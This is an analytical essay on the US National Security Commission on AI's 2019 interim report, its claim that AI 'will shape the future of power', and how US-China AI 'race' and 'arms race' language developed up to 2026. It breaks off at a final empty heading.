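# The US AI commission's 2019 claim that AI "will shape the future of power"

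## What the commission told Congress in November 2019

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary federal body that advised the US Congress and president from 2019 to 2021 on what artificial intelligence (AI) means for national security. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. On 4 November 2019, sixteen months before its full recommendations, the commission sent Congress an interim report. The commissioners wrote that developments in AI could not be separated from strategic competition with China, and that AI "will shape the future of power". Much of the report's 52 pages of argument is more guarded than these two statements, which together suggest a contest between the two countries for world leadership.

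### The commission and its moment

Congress created the commission in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019, one of the yearly laws that set US defence policy. Congress asked it for "methods and means" of advancing AI and related technologies to meet the country's security needs. The mandate extended beyond weapons to economic competitiveness, research funding, the workforce, data standards, international cooperation and ethics. C4ISRNET's *Googlers headline new commission on AI and national security* reported that the commission had $10 million and 22 months, and said this was "probably not" enough to shape the future of AI. According to slides that NSCAI (2020) released to a privacy group, the interim report was due in May 2019 and the final one in October 2020, but both dates slipped.

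The commission had 15 members, including its vice chairman, Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. Inside Defense reported that executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle would sit with former security officials and academics. Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021) named Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andy Jassy of Amazon; Andrew Moore of Google was also a commissioner. All four companies sell cloud computing, and the commission went on to urge the Pentagon to spend heavily on it and to buy more commercial AI. The companies stood to gain from this advice, though it may well have been sound.

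The commission began work at a tense moment. In July 2017 the Chinese government published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, notes that the plan appeared less than two months after the Google-owned program AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie at the board game Go. In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. The commissioners did not repeat this remark. In January 2018 the US National Defense Strategy put competition between states ahead of terrorism as the Pentagon's chief concern. In *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, Hass and Balin described great power competition as the organising principle of American foreign policy under President Trump.

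### Where the two sentences stand

In the opening letter of NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019, p. 1), Schmidt and Work said that developments in AI "cannot be separated from the emerging strategic competition with China" and the wider geopolitical landscape. They feared that rival states and non-state groups would use AI against Americans and their allies in attacks on infrastructure, in disinformation and in war. They added that China had already used AI to commit human rights violations, and that other authoritarian governments would copy it.

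"The development of AI will shape the future of power" appears only on page 9, in a passage headed "Why Does AI Matter?" It follows a paragraph on "AI winters", periods when disappointing results had led to cuts in research funding. In the next sentence, the commissioners tied this power to the economy. The country with the most resilient and productive economy, they wrote, would be best placed "to seize the mantle of world leadership"; that economy would depend on innovation, and innovation on AI. They then listed the fields that AI would advance, starting with commerce and transport and ending with national defence. The paragraph does not mention China. NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, a chapter of the 2021 final report, repeats the claim about the economic base.

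Summaries tend to obscure how far apart the report's statements were. Wladawsky-Berger (2020) joined a sentence from page 6, on the return of great power competition, directly to sentences from the page 1 letter and presented the result as the report's opening statements. Red Team Analysis Society's *U.S. National Security Commission for Artificial Intelligence Interim report* (2019) took the page 9 sentence out of its economic paragraph, used it to show that AI was now a crucial element of power and a geopolitical stake, and said that the report repeated it. MuckRock's *The U.S. needs to “get AI right” — and fast — says government group* wrongly gave China's target year as 2040.

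### Principles and lines of effort

The commissioners did not yet offer final recommendations or costed priorities. They offered seven principles on which all of them agreed:

1. Global leadership in AI is a national security priority.
2. Adopting AI for defence and security is urgent.
3. Companies and government share responsibility for the nation's security.
4. People remain essential, so the country must train its own specialists and keep attracting foreign ones.
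5. Measures to protect American technology must preserve free inquiry, free enterprise and the free flow of ideas.
6. Ethics and strategic necessity are compatible.
7. American uses of AI must reflect American values, including the rule of law.

NSCAI admitted that guarding technology is in tension with keeping research open. The commissioners wanted any restriction to be narrow and address a specific threat, and conceded that there were "no easy answers".

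Most of the report then sets out five "lines of effort", which largely concern the American government's own failings. The commissioners found that the request for core AI research funding outside defence had grown by less than 2 percent in a year. The National Science Foundation, which pays for most federally funded computer science at universities, spent $165 million on core AI research in 2018 and turned down another $185 million in well-rated proposals for lack of money.

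The commissioners blamed procedure more than technology for delays in applying AI to security missions. Developers might write a military application in two weeks, then wait more than six months for permission to use the necessary data and up to another year for permission to run it on an existing network. The commissioners also found that the government had a severe shortage of AI skills and that the national talent pool relied heavily on students and workers from abroad.

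To protect American advantages, the commissioners favoured export controls on the machines that make computer chips. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands together had about 90 percent of that industry, so the commissioners insisted that the controls be multilateral. Unilateral controls would hurt American firms and push research overseas without much affecting what adversaries could buy. The last line of effort was cooperation, mainly with allies, though the commissioners left room for talks with China and Russia about AI safety and nuclear stability.

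### What the short quotation leaves out

When the commissioners wrote that AI would shape the future of power, they meant "narrow" AI, systems built for particular jobs such as searching satellite images, spotting cyberattacks and predicting when equipment needs repair. On page 7 they described artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to perform all the intellectual tasks that people can, but they set it aside for the near term because experts disagreed so widely about when it might arrive. They compared their position to that of Americans in the late nineteenth century trying to foresee what electricity would do to war and society.

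The commissioners wrote on page 6 that "AI is not hidden in a top secret Manhattan Project", referring to the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The algorithms were public, the tools were spreading and many governments had published AI plans, so the United States could not claim to be surprised if it lost its lead. On page 25 they cited the Apollo space programme and the Human Genome Project as proof that the US government knew how to fund ambitious technology, so they were not advising against a great national project.

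Fortune (2019) counted more than 50 mentions of China in the document, and many are severe. NSCAI wrote of a "dystopian surveillance state", of facial recognition used against minorities, and of "military-civil fusion", the Communist Party's policy of making civilian technology available to the army. The commissioners also feared that, on current trends, the United States could cease to be the main base for AI research within a decade. Their evidence was less complete than the warning suggests. In an endnote, they acknowledged large gaps in the data on Chinese public spending on AI. Some reports put it in the tens of billions of dollars, while other analyses put it at only a few billion in 2018.

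Pages 18 to 20 describe what the commissioners called entanglement between the two countries. American universities had trained many of China's best AI researchers, and American laboratories relied on Chinese nationals. At one leading conference, about 9 percent of authors from US institutions were probably Chinese citizens. Companies from each country ran laboratories in the other, and investors from each put money into the other's start-ups. The commissioners cited Justice Department figures showing that China was involved in more than 90 percent of the department's cases of state-linked economic espionage between 2011 and 2018. But they also noted, in an endnote, that most transfers of AI know-how to China took legal routes such as purchases, joint ventures, investment and education abroad.

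Businesses and universities had warned the commissioners that separating the American and Chinese systems would do harm. American laboratories could lose skilled people and some of their insight into Chinese advances, while China might build its own substitutes faster. The commissioners concluded that "the choice need not be a binary one between cooperating and disentangling". They said they were still looking for specific measures that would keep the useful links and block the harmful ones.

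The commissioners also listed American strengths. The United States had three-quarters of the world's top 100 AI start-ups, and about 80 percent of the foreign students who earned computer science doctorates there stayed afterwards. Including both countries' allies made the American advantage even larger. The commissioners thought China's huge stores of data might be less of an advantage than commonly believed, because data on Chinese shoppers is very useful for understanding those shoppers but may not help much with anything else.

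### Competition, race and arms race

NSCAI wrote of relations with China, "We are in a strategic competition. AI will be at the center", and repeated the words in a pull quote. A strategic competition is a long rivalry between states over military, economic and political advantage, with no defined end and with room for cooperation. The US–China contest over technology is the standard example. USCC, Congress's advisory body on China, still used the term five years later in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), which opens with a "long-term strategic competition" between the two countries.

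In a race, rivals pursue the same goal and it matters who gets there first. The Soviet Union and the United States raced to land people on the Moon, and the United States won with the Apollo program. In an arms race, rival states build up military capability in response to each other, with no end point. During the Cold War, the United States developed small battlefield nuclear weapons to offset the Soviet Union's larger conventional forces. After the Soviets reached nuclear parity, the Americans turned to guided weapons and stealth aircraft.

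The phrase "arms race" appears in the interim report only in three of its 239 endnotes, each time in the title of the same article, *Killer Apps: The Real Dangers of an AI Arms Race*, by the defence analyst Paul Scharre. Scharre was an adviser to the commission, and two of those notes cite the article in support of AI safety research and of talks with Chinese researchers. The commissioners used "race" in their own words once, in an endnote on the "current state of the race" between the United States and China.

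After the Cold War example above, which comes from page 29 of the interim report, NSCAI argued that rivals had again caught up and that AI was the key to the next leap in American military technology. The passage describes one side of an arms race without using the term. Gizmodo Australia used it that same week, telling readers that the panel feared the United States was falling too far behind China and Russia in "the AI arms race".

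## Will AI decide which nations are powerful?

The economic argument on page 9 of the interim report takes up one short paragraph. Written out, it has three premises:

1. World leadership goes to the nation with the most resilient and productive economy.
2. Such an economy depends on innovation.
3. Innovation will depend on AI.

NSCAI softened the first two a little. The strongest economy would be "best positioned" to lead, and its base "increasingly" depended on innovation. But even if all three premises are true, they show only that AI matters to national power. They do not show that the United States has to stay ahead of China in AI, which the commissioners also wanted Congress to accept. That conclusion needs two more premises, which the paragraph leaves unstated:

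4. The country that develops the best AI gains the most from it.
5. A lead in AI lasts long enough to use.

### From innovation to leadership

Economic strength and world leadership are linked, but only loosely. Switzerland has one of the most productive economies in the world but is not a leading power, so size must matter too. The American economy became larger than Britain's in the late nineteenth century, yet the United States did not take over Britain's leading role until the 1940s. The Soviet Union remained a military superpower for about four decades with a much smaller economy than the American one. A productive economy is probably necessary for lasting leadership, but its effect can take half a century to appear.

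The premise that innovation will depend on AI looks stronger now than it did in 2019. The commissioners called AI a general-purpose technology, one that, like electricity, spreads across the whole economy and keeps improving. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, four Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) apply three tests for such a technology: wide diffusion, many related innovations, and continued improvement in the core technology. They find that AI appears to pass all three. They also think AI is already speeding up research, citing protein science, the writing of code for AI research, and the apparent resolution in 2026 of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

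The word "innovation" weakens the argument because it can mean inventing something or putting it to use, and NSCAI used it both ways. On page 24, the commissioners said American competitiveness depended on "technological breakthroughs". Two pages earlier, they had written that, in the history of military innovation, reforming organisations and getting a technology adopted mattered as much as solving the technical problems. A country can be good at one and bad at the other, so it is important to know which one brings power.

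### Algorithmic warfare

The commissioners also described a more direct route from AI to power, which they called "algorithmic warfare" (page 10). Armed forces would build AI into their sensors, command systems and weapons, which would perceive, decide and act faster and more accurately than people can. Once both sides had such systems, their algorithms would be fighting each other, and speed and accuracy would matter more than the number of troops, the quantity of arms or the range of the weapons. The advantage would go to the side with better data, connections, computing power, algorithms and security.

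If this is right, a poorer country with better software could beat a richer one, and the economic premises would hardly matter. But NSCAI was careful, attributing the prediction to what "some believe" and, on page 22, placing most national security uses of AI in "the realm of theory and possibility". Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was blunter that week, warning that the "speed, chaos, and bloodiness" of combat with AI would shock Americans, according to Gizmodo Australia. Yet he also called the task "a multigenerational problem", which doesn't fit the idea of a contest that a quick lead could settle.

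The commissioners compared AI to electricity on page 14, and the comparison is useful. Over decades, electricity went into searchlights, ships' power systems, radios and the factories that made arms, but it gave armies and navies no single decisive weapon. In *Engines of Power* (2021), the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argue from this case that general-purpose technologies change military power broadly, slowly and largely through the civilian economy. They expect the gains to go to armed forces that can draw on a strong industrial base in the new technology.

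### Invention and diffusion

Ding, who was an adviser to the commission, has made the fullest case against the premise that the country with the best AI gains the most. *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) challenges the leading-sector theory, which holds that the first country to adopt a disruptive technology in key industries goes on to dominate the world economy, as a review from the IMF (2024) summarises it. Historians such as Paul Kennedy popularised the theory, but Ding thinks it misreads the industrial revolutions it is based on. In his account, diffusion mattered most, meaning the spread of a general-purpose technology into everyday use across the economy, and the country that spread it best was sometimes not the one that had invented most.

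The clearest case is the American overtaking of Britain between 1870 and 1914. Chemistry was one of the most exciting new sciences of the day, but Germany dominated the new chemical industry, and its firms made most of the world's synthetic dyes. On the leading-sector theory, the United States should have been ahead in such fields. Ding told The Wire China that the country was "very far from the scientific research frontier" in these years. Its advantage was in machine tools, a duller technology. New tools could cut wood and metal so precisely that parts were interchangeable, so factories no longer needed skilled workers to file each piece by hand. American firms adopted this method in one industry after another.

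Ding attributes their success to what the book calls skill infrastructure. The United States trained many ordinary mechanical engineers, and its engineers agreed on common standards for things like screw threads, so methods that worked in one trade could spread to others. Britain had excellent inventors but fewer such engineers. American productivity pulled ahead of Britain's, and the United States then became the economic leader.

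Ding explains two other periods in a similar way. In the first industrial revolution, Ding said in ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Britain outgrew France and the Netherlands more because iron machinery gradually spread across its economy than because of its famous cotton mills. In the 1980s, Japan led in semiconductors and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake them. According to a review in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, Ding argues that the United States stayed ahead because it put computers to use more widely and had far more software engineers to do it.

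The theory is built on only three periods, so it could owe something to the choice of cases, although the book adds statistical analysis. A more specific worry is that diffusion favours the follower only when the follower can get the technology, which may be harder with AI. American manufacturers could buy, copy or build machine tools without a rival's permission, but the owner of an AI model can refuse to sell access to it, and a government can restrict the chips that run it. Whether China can get the technology depends partly on how long leads last.

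If Ding is right, the commission's advice is sounder than its claim that AI "will shape the future of power." The commission complained about a shortage of AI skills and a military that waited months for permission to use data, and both problems slow the diffusion of AI. Ding's theory suggests that a country could build the best models and still lose ground by adopting AI slowly. It does not predict American decline, because Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI through its economy.

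### How the 2019 forecasts turned out

NSCAI listed "trendlines of concern" on page 17, and the numerical ones measured research, the input to invention. It quoted a study by the Allen Institute for AI, which found that Chinese researchers were "poised to overtake" Americans in the most-cited 10 percent of AI papers in 2020 and in the top 1 percent by 2025. It also cited a projection that China would pass the United States in total research and development spending within ten years.

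The forecast for the top 10 percent came true roughly on time. In 2023 the newspaper Nikkei, using data from the publisher Elsevier, counted 7,401 Chinese papers in that group for 2021, about 70 percent more than the American total. The top 1 percent is harder to judge. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 looked at a much smaller group, the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2023, and found that American institutions had contributed about half and Chinese ones about a third. Those papers came out two years before the forecast's target date, but the figures suggest slower change at the very top.

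According to OECD figures, China's total research spending in 2023 was about 96 percent of the American level after adjusting for prices, six years before the projection's deadline. At market exchange rates, China spent only about half as much as the United States. The adjusted figure is the better guide to how many researchers each country can hire, so the projection looks sound.

The commissioners were less accurate in what they inferred from these trends. They feared that the sophistication and global reach of China's technology companies might "soon eclipse" those of American ones. Seven years later American companies still have the best public models despite China's success in papers, so counting papers was a poor way to predict who would build the leading systems. American companies also have most of the hardware. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter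 of the research group Epoch AI, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

### How long a lead lasts

The best Chinese models are now a few months behind the best American ones. Most measurements concern open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download. For each of these models, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies the first day on which a public closed model reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Anthropic's newest model had the highest score, 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

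The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind in October. They warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested the previous version and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten in its earlier tests. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged that version "significantly less capable" in cybersecurity than the strongest closed US models.

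These figures leave out whatever American companies have built but not released, which would make the true gap longer. They also leave out Chinese models that nobody can download, which could make it shorter. Still, several groups using different tests have found a lag of months rather than years.

Falling costs also erode a lead. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for four hundredths of a cent a question. The decline slows as a capability ages, to a little under fivefold a year after two years, and benchmarks are an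 imperfect guide to the cost of real work. But many governments and companies will soon be able to afford an ability that only a rich laboratory can afford this year.

A lead in computing power has proved more durable than a lead in models. A country with more computing power can run more copies of a model, and so hand over more work to AI, even when its rival has models of similar quality. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports research finding that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the supply of chips. It is therefore doubtful that a lead in any particular model lasts long enough to use, but fairly plausible that a lead in computing power does.

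### A decisive strategic advantage

All of this assumes that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. People who expect much more of it make a serious argument that being a few months ahead at the right time could be enough to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described how AI could give one country a decisive lead. In his scenario, AI systems become able to do the work of AI researchers, which he thought plausible by 2027. A company then runs many millions of copies, which make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. This produces superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work, which speeds up weapons research and industry. Aschenbrenner compared a lead of one to three years at that stage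 to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991, when better technology let one army destroy another with very few losses. If this happened, the trailing country could not rely on the technology spreading to catch up, because the contest would already be over.

Eric Schmidt came to a related view after chairing the commission. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accept that a state with sole control of superintelligence might be able to disable a rival's nuclear deterrent, for instance by locating its submarines. But they expect rivals to foresee this and sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and then, if those failed, with strikes on data centres. A country might therefore never get to use its lead, even if superintelligence could give it that power. Neither work supports the argument on page 9, because the commissioners had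 set general AI aside and were writing about narrow systems.

Events in 2026 support part of this reply. In April, AISI tested two American models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and recorded some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had ever seen. Disclosures of critical software flaws surged in October, and Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, treats this as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that the companies had told the US government first. Secret knowledge of that kind, held by one government, is close to what Aschenbrenner described.

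But it did not stay with one company. The two firms made their discoveries separately, and they said that newer encryption standards were unaffected. Chinese open-weight models are not far behind at finding ordinary software flaws. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each by studying fixes that had not yet reached users. AI has become a serious cyberweapon, but so far the capability has spread within months.

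The lag between the two countries should also grow if AI research in the leading laboratories has started to accelerate itself. In Raschka's data, the lag has shrunk. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was 130 days behind when its weights were released, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the data exclude private models and because a shorter lag can hide a bigger difference in ability when progress is speeding up. Still, it would be hard to reconcile with a lead in public models that was already growing rapidly.

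The economic effects are smaller still. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the stock market boom that came with it. Those figures measure extra spending, not productivity, and Furman finds the signs that AI makes workers more productive "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues agree that the effect on productivity has been small so far, and think the recent improvement in American productivity mostly predates generative AI. They note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

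That is evidence against better models quickly increasing national power. It is much weaker evidence about the long run, and Carollo and colleagues themselves think large, lasting productivity gains are likely. Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors did not greatly raise productivity in American factories until the 1920s.

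## From strategic competition to an AI arms race

American talk of an AI race with China is about two years older than the interim report. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates it to China's AI plan of July 2017. That year, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and argued that keeping up would take billions in public money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. That November Schmidt, who then chaired Google's parent company, predicted that the American lead would last "over the next five years" before China caught up "extremely quickly", according to TechYes' *Eric Schmidt says America needs to ‘get its act together’* (2017). Because the idea predates the commission, the commission could only have influenced how it developed afterwards.

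In *Mainframes* (2020), Andrew Imbrie and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried to measure how common such language was. They analysed more than 4,000 English-language articles about AI from a seven-year period. The number of articles that framed AI development as a competition rose, but their share fell because total coverage of AI grew faster. "Competition" is a broader category than "arms race". The study also came out before the commission's final report, so it cannot show whether the commission changed anything.

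### The first week

On the day the interim report came out, Schmidt said that China led in facial recognition and financial technology, but that "this does not mean that they're ahead … overall". FedScoop's *China’s lead on some aspects of AI doesn’t mean it’s ahead ‘overall’* reported that Schmidt considered the West clearly ahead in inventing AI, though China might sometimes be faster to adopt it at scale. Work said the commissioners had "tried not to have a scorecard", but also that they wanted America to "win the competition, regardless of who the competitor is".

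Gizmodo's reporter supplied the phrase "AI arms race," but Schmidt came close to it in his speech at the commission's conference that week: "There's no question the game is set… and we have to win." He also recommended working with competitors on AI safety. The commissioners' written report was more careful than their talk of winning at the conference. Axios' *The unanswered questions in America's AI strategy* reported that China was "on every tongue" there. Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense, told the audience that it was a mistake to frame the competition as one between two countries. She saw an authoritarian state trying to spread its model and a coalition of democracies opposing it.

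### The final report of 2021

By March 2021 the commission's written language had caught up with its spoken language. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, which opens the final report, Schmidt and Work wrote that "we must win the AI competition" that was intensifying strategic competition with China. They used "win" five times in the letter and "race" once, when calling for countries to cooperate and "race together" on projects such as vaccines.

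The commissioners also became more confident in their prediction of algorithmic warfare. In 2019 they had attributed it to what "some believe". In the final report, as quoted in The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*, they wrote that "warfare will pit algorithm against algorithm", although they had no war between such systems to point to in either year.

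They did leave room for cooperation. Klein reported in the South China Morning Post that they thought the United States could compete "without ending collaborative AI research". Schmidt told Axios, "We don't have to have a cold war."

The term "arms race" came from commentators on the report, some of whom strongly opposed such a race. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) put the term in quotation marks when describing the competition that the commission wanted America to win. The Nation used it without quotation marks, arguing that the report would fuel a new arms race. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* asserted that the commissioners had declared an arms race, but in the sentence it cited, they warned only that America would probably lose its leadership in AI within a decade.

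### From the commission to the chip controls

The commission closed on 1 October 2021. Four days later Schmidt announced the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private think tank under the Schmidt family's foundation. Its mission was to prepare America to "win the techno-economic competition between now and 2030". Much of the commission's staff moved to SCSP. Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, became its chief executive, and Work and Flournoy joined its board. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, described SCSP in 2023 as having the same leadership and stated goals as the commission. It argued that the AI race had grown from "a sporadic talking point" into an institutional position.

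The commission's clearest effect on policy concerns computer chips. The commissioners proposed in their final report that the government spend about $35 billion to revive American chip manufacturing, and Congress provided about $52 billion in August 2022. But members of Congress had already introduced bills for such subsidies in 2020, so the commission was supporting an effort that others had begun.

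The commission had also recommended that the United States stay two generations ahead of China in chip manufacturing. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told an SCSP summit that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The commission had wanted equipment controls too, but its main condition was that the United States act together with Japan and the Netherlands. The administration adopted a harsher policy than the commission had proposed and at first acted without those two countries, which agreed to comparable limits only in early 2023.

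Staff link the commission to the controls, but only weakly. Transformer, relying on an investigation by WIRED, traces the controls to several people who had overlapped at CSET and in the White House science office, naming Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. Only Matheny had served on the commission, and he left the White House to run the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, three months before the rules came out. The controls can be traced to CSET at least as plausibly as to the commission. Schmidt has claimed some of the credit. According to ITHome's *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源：不受我们控制，我很不喜欢* (2026), a Chinese news item on his dislike of China's open-source AI, he said at an SCSP event that he and others in government had worked hard to keep AI chips out of China, and that the policy was starting to fail.

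### A "Manhattan Project" for AGI

In its annual report of 19 November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) made its first recommendation to Congress a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The report still described a strategic competition with China, so it used the language of both a race and a competition.

The USCC is separate from Schmidt's commission and much older, and its proposal departs from what the commission had advised. In 2019 the commissioners had set AGI aside and pointed out that AI was not hidden in a Manhattan Project. Schmidt and two co-authors warned against the USCC's idea in March 2025 (Nolan, 2025). Mao and Patel (2024) reported in Harvard's student newspaper that, the evening before the USCC published its report, Schmidt told an audience there that America was falling behind China in AI, having said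 a year earlier that it was ahead. The USCC had finished its report by then, so the two events are best treated as a coincidence, though their timing could suggest a link.

The evidence for the recommendation was poor. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the report's 793 pages, all in passages recommending that America race to build it. Jacob Helberg, a USCC member and adviser to the head of the defence software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", but Obsolete found nothing in the report to support the claim.

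### The race becomes official

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by saying that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. This language merely resembles that of Schmidt's commission, on which none of the plan's signatories had sat.

The goal had also changed. Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was close. For David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". This is a contest for customers. A country can lose it even if nobody builds AGI, and selling chips to China could count as progress. American officials kept using the word "race" through a change of president, but they disagreed about what counted as winning.

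By June 2026 a cabinet member was calling the competition an arms race. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) opens with a recording of Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, saying that America "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". In an accompanying clip, Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, spoke only of keeping a lead. Ryan Hass, the host, said the administration used the race to explain its drive for more energy production and less regulation.

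### Does "arms race" describe it?

Researchers were criticizing the description of AI competition as a race before the interim report. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University argued that talk of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing. They argued that it discourages the slow consultation that a risky technology needs, makes rivals less willing to talk to each other, and may lead governments that believe it to start the race they fear. Their argument about these consequences doesn't settle whether the description is true.

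Two advisers to the commission disputed the idea of an AI arms race. Heather Roff argued in *The frame problem* (2019) that AI is not a weapon but a broad set of techniques with mostly civilian uses. Countries compete over it in many fields at once, so counting it like warships misrepresents what they are building. Paul Scharre, whose own article had put "arms race" into the interim report's endnotes, rejected the term in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Political scientists usually reserve it for rivals that drive each other's military spending up abnormally fast. Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon had spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, or 0.7 percent of its budget. He still thought military competition in AI was real and risky.

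The spending argument has since weakened. By Transformer's figures, which use a narrower definition, the Pentagon's AI request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, still only about a fifth of 1 percent of the defence budget. For 2026, though, the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, a category that overlaps with AI. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at CSET examined 343 Chinese military contracts and estimated that China's armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI equipment.

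There is also evidence that each side is reacting to the other. Schmidt's commission wrote in 2021 that China saw AI as a way of "leapfrogging" American superiority in conventional weapons. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems, and presented it as an answer to China's numerical advantage in ships, missiles and troops. "Arms race" is now a reasonable description of the competition in drones and other autonomous weapons, but a poor one of AI as a whole, because companies build most AI for paying customers.

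### What China wants from AI

A race also requires rivals to pursue the same goal, and most of the evidence suggests that the United States and China do not. Transformer notes that China's AI+ Initiative, its most detailed national plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The plan concentrates on using AI across industry. The five-year plan released in March 2026 refers to exploring "development paths" for general AI, which is a weak commitment by the standards of such plans. The usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, called the Chinese "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they take AI very seriously without making AGI their overriding goal.

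A secretive government's published plans are weak evidence of its intentions, but spending and hardware are harder to hide. Transformer points out that Beijing has made no concerted move to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a state project to build AGI would probably require. Private investment is also smaller in China than in the United States. Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies that say they want to build AGI, raised about $2 billion in its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

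Still, the leaders of DeepSeek and Alibaba have also said AGI is a goal. David Edelman, a former White House official, thought "race" was an oversimplification but added that the idea was "more baked into the dynamic in China", where it is a political and economic imperative. China may also intend to follow quickly. The physicist Steve Hsu, a long-time China hawk, returned from meetings there in 2024 and reported that people had no interest in an AI arms race because they expected to catch up within a few years of any American breakthrough.

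China may still be a serious competitor. If Ding is right that diffusion decides which economies lead, a country concentrating on adoption may be competing for what matters most, and American officials who watch only for a Chinese AGI project could miss it.

### Who gains from the race

Transformer, the AI Now Institute and Responsible Statecraft accuse the people promoting the race of profiting from it. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Leopold Aschenbrenner called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to beat China, then started a fund that invests in energy companies, chips and data centres. Transformer put the fund's size at more than $1.5 billion.

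CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while the commission was operating, without public disclosure. He took part in Anthropic's May 2021 funding round, after the commission had published its final report but before it closed. In 2023 he founded White Stork, which develops AI attack drones for Ukraine.

CNBC found no sign that Schmidt had broken any rules, and Congress had deliberately filled the commission with people from the industry. In their 2021 letter, Schmidt and Work also worried that only "a few big companies and powerful states" could make the largest breakthroughs, and they wanted public money to make research resources more widely available. Self-enrichment alone does not easily explain this, or why companies cite the same race to support opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls so that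 China falls behind, whereas Nvidia, which sells the chips, argues that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world".

The critics have interests too. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also paid for some of the research groups behind the chip controls, as Transformer discloses in the article. A financial stake is a good reason to check a claim about China, but it doesn't make the claim false. The stronger complaint against Schmidt is about disclosure, because members of Congress who were told in 2021 that they should spend tens of billions of dollars on AI had good reason to want to know what the chairman owned.

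### Schmidt's later views

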